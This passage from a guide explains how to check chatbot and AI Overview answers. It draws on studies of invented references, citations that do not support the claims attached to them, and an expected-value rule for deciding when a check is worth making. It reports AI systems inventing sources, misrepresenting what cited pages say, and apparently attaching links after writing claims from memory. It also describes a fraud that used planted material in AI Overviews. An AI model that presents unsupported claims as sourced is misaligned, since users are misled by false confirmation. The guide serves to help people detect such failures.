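The two publishers also differed from most users because they complained about false statements that Google had shown to other people, and didn't need to have believed or acted on a summary themselves. If a passenger misses the deadline for suing her airline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, the court will still apply the real deadline, and the Munich ruling doesn't settle whether the chatbot's owner would owe her anything.

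## Checking an answer and deciding when a check is worth it

The passenger will probably suffer the consequences of a wrong answer herself, but checking every sentence of a long one could take longer than doing the research without a chatbot. She should start with the claims that matter and the easiest checks.

1. Pick out the claims on which the decision depends.
2. See whether each of them has a citation.
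3. Open the cited page, and make sure that it exists, contains the claim and is current.
4. Find out who stands behind the page.
5. Look for another source that doesn't copy it.
6. For law, medicine and large sums of money, go to the official text or a professional.

A claim in a chatbot's answer matters if the user would act differently if they knew it was false. In a reply about a cancelled flight, the claims that matter are usually the amount, the airline's liability and the deadline, but not the history of the regulation.

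These steps test what an answer contains, so they can miss what it leaves out. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and graded its AI Overviews against criteria written by doctors. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and false statements for 11%. A missing warning has no citation to check, which is a good reason to take serious medical questions to a professional even when every stated claim is correct.

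### Whether the source exists

A chatbot that answers from memory may invent a source. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. In 55.4% of the replies, the title matched no paper in four large indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests, to 98.4% for the tiny Ministral 3B. For the five models released in 2026, it was 35.3%. Most of the passages were first published with an invented reference, so some may have had no obvious real paper to cite.

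Some replies combined a real title with the index number of an unrelated paper. One gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease, but the number led to a paper on orthodontics. A user should compare the title on the page with the title in the answer, because a link that opens may lead to the wrong paper.

Invented links are rarer when the chatbot searches. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 user prompts through 2026 models. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a higher rate of invented links, from 3.0% to 13.3% depending on the model, and that 5.4% to 18.5% of links didn't open.

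A dead link doesn't prove that the chatbot made the source up. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a citation of the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment that failed because its web address had gone out of use months earlier. Searching for the source's title will usually show whether it exists.

### Whether the page supports the claim

Most links lead to a real page on the right subject, so the more common problem is that the page doesn't contain the claim. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis studied this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims, and had a language model compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

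The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of them, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. One overview listed AXS as a ticket seller for the Coachella festival, although none of its sources mentioned AXS. Another described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a single loop around it. The researchers couldn't read cited social media posts. If those posts supported every claim they might have supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%.

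Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support. They estimate that the cited pages backed only 56.7% of the cited statements in the health overviews they studied (plausible range 45% to 69%), and 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

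Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health, so the subject doesn't explain the gap. But they had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used long, detailed questions written to test medical chatbots. Xu and colleagues also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it. The program Agnoli and colleagues used was stricter than human readers, and their estimate corrects for this only roughly.

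Chatbots have similar trouble. Seo and colleagues used ten models with web search to answer 11,200 questions from expert forums. A language model then checked 761,495 citations in the answers and rated 30.6% as misrepresenting the source or having no basis in it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested models that write long research reports. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited facts.

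| Study | What the researchers checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews on trending searches | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in AI Overviews on health | About 57% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations in answers to expert forum questions | 69% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited facts in research reports | 39% to 77% |

Onweller and colleagues may have been too strict, since they treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. This objection applies less to their comparison of short and long searches. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long report with many links therefore needs more checking than a short one.

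A chatbot that cites more often isn't necessarily more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 gave a link in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave one in 84.7% and was accurate in 93.7%. This may be because the model writes a sentence from memory and then finds a link for it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model's decision to attach a citation was separate from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

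#### What a failed citation means

A claim can be true even if the linked page doesn't contain it. Amani and colleagues found that the page linked beside a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, but many other claims were supported by a different link in the same answer or by a page the chatbot had found and not cited. The other links are therefore worth trying before giving up on a claim. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the chatbot had found.

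ChatGPT's unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while claims supported by the link beside them scored 3.47. But Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was. They graded whole answers, mostly on what was missing, so their result is only weak evidence about single claims. A citation that doesn't support its claim is a moderate reason to doubt the claim, which still needs a source.

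A user can make this step easier by asking the chatbot to quote the sentence it relies on, then searching the page for those words. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), about 98% of the clinical claims made by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 came with a quotation that matched the source word for word, compared with at most 63% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. The user should still read the surrounding paragraph, because an exact quotation may come from a passage about a different group of patients or an older version of a rule.

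If the claim is about a rule, the user should also look for the date from which it applies.

### Who stands behind the page

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source. Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. When they asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others marketing blogs. The models that chose better sources weren't the ones that reported them most faithfully. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented 42.3%, while a Claude Haiku model used unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented 12.3%.

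Fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar publisher by *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page and looking up what others say about whoever made it. *ReadProbe* (2023) summarises the study by Wineburg and McGrew that identified the method. They watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers evaluate websites. The students and historians stayed on the page and read it, while the fact-checkers soon opened new tabs and searched. The fact-checkers judged the sites more accurately and in less time. They also had more practice at the task, so the study can't show how much of their advantage came from the method.

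Experiments that teach the method to other people give better evidence. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of courses on judging sources. On average, people who took a course scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than people who didn't, which would put a typical participant ahead of about 66% of the untaught group. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches compared. But results varied so much that a new course could plausibly be anything from slightly harmful to very helpful.

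*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports less encouraging results from a randomised trial of 2,666 German adults. Teaching lateral reading only slightly improved people's ability to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. After two weeks, the taught groups no longer differed detectably from the control group, partly because everyone had improved. Although the trial shows that a brief lesson has little lasting effect, looking up a publisher may still help people who do it, and the search takes a minute or two.

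Lateral reading can go wrong if the other pages repeat the first one. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a real company whose fictional website, together with Google's AI answers, nearly convinced an investigative reporter that he had missed something major. The company was supposedly an oil storage multinational, but its listed phone numbers matched those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office. Details such as a phone number or an entry in an official register are useful because a person can check them without relying on anyone's description of the company.

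Two pages that share an unusual phrase or the same mistake probably have a common origin and should count as one source. A second chatbot that read those pages should not count as another. On legal questions, users can avoid most of the trouble of judging whether sources are independent by reading the legislation or the court's own rules. They can settle many questions about medicines by asking a pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the box, and a tax authority publishes its own rates and deadlines.

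### When a check pays

Each of these steps takes time, and many answers aren't worth it. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of the check, including the user's time. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the user pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is the better choice when

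*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a traveller is about to book a non-refundable $2,000 trip because a chatbot told her she needs no visa. If *p* is 0.05, *d* is 0.8 and *c*, the value of the time she needs to look up the embassy's rules, is $10, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80, so she should do it. If she instead wants to know whether a café is open, and a wrong answer would waste a $5 bus fare, a check with the same values is worth only $0.20, so she should skip it. With these values, checking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $250.

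The rule also shows when to stop checking. If the traveller's check finds no error, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 5% to about 1%. A second check, equally good and fully independent, would be worth about $17, more than its $10 cost. If that check also finds no error, the chance falls to about 0.2%, and a third check would be worth only about $3.

#### Where the rule fails

The user often doesn't know *p*. Published tests give rough error rates for common kinds of question, but nobody has measured them for an obscure rule in a small country. She can instead work out how large *p* would have to be for the check to be worth it. For the $2,000 trip, the threshold is 10/(0.8 × 2,000), or about 0.6%, and few people would expect a chatbot to be wrong about visa rules less often than that. For the café, *p* would have to exceed 250%, which is impossible, so the check isn't worth it.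 Her guess about *p* affects the decision only in cases between these two.

A bigger danger is that *d* is much lower than it looks. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used planted material in Google's AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Searching for his name, normally a sensible precaution, could return the lie. If *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the check on a $2,000 decision is worth only $10, and the rule doesn't count the added harm of a false confirmation making the victim more confident. The risk is highest in a data void. Checking a source the liar can't edit, such as the team's own roster, keeps *d* high.

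The rule also treats losses as if they average out. A one-in-two chance of losing $100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50,000 both have an expected loss of $50. Most people can recover from losing $100 several times, but losing $50,000 could cost a family its home. A wrong dose may do permanent harm. When a loss would be this serious, the user should check even if the expected loss is small. Checking is less urgent when a mistake is easy to undo. For example, a traveller who can cancel her booking for free risks very little by booking now and checking tonight.

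### A worked check

Suppose the passenger whose flight from Madrid to Berlin was cancelled asks about her rights and gets a reply with four claims:

- The airline owes her €400, with a link to the Council of the EU.
- A mistake in the crew schedule doesn't excuse the airline, with no link.
- The 2026 reform already applies in full, with a link to a claims firm.
- She has three years to sue, with a link to a travel blog.

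She values her time at €20 an hour. She uses rough error rates from published tests for *p* and guesses the other figures.

| Claim | *p* | *d* | *L* | Value of a check | Cost | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 0.05 | 0.9 | €150 | €6.75 | €1 (3 minutes) | Yes |
| Liability | 0.13 | 0.8 | €60 | €6.24 | €3 (9 minutes) | Yes |
| Reform | 0.20 | 0.9 | €0 | €0 | €1 (3 minutes) | No |
| Deadline | 0.13 | 0.9 | €400 | €46.80 | €5 (15 minutes) | Yes |

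The link opens the Council's page, and the rules there on distance and notice set the amount for her flight at €400. The Council helped make the law, so she doesn't need another source.

**The liability.** She has no link to open, so she looks for official guidance on the regulation and searches it for "crew". She expects it to treat crew planning as the airline's own responsibility, which would support the claim. The claim also depends on why the airline cancelled, which no website can confirm, so she writes to the airline to ask.

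The claim about the reform is the most likely of the four to be wrong, and it is wrong, because most of the new provisions don't apply yet. But she loses nothing by not checking it, since the reform didn't change the amount she is owed and she isn't relying on any of the new rights.

The blog post does give the deadline as "three years", but it has no date and names no law. A search for the publisher shows that it earns commission from a claims firm. Another blog has the same sentence, so she counts the two as one source and checks the country's official legislation website. If the law sets a two-year deadline, waiting until the third year would have cost her the whole €400.

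She might still have picked the wrong provision, since a special rule for air travel could override the general one. Paying a lawyer €100 would cost more than the check is worth, but a free consumer advice service could answer the question in one phone call. She can also make the exact deadline matter less by sending her claim this week and, if the airline refuses, going to court within months.
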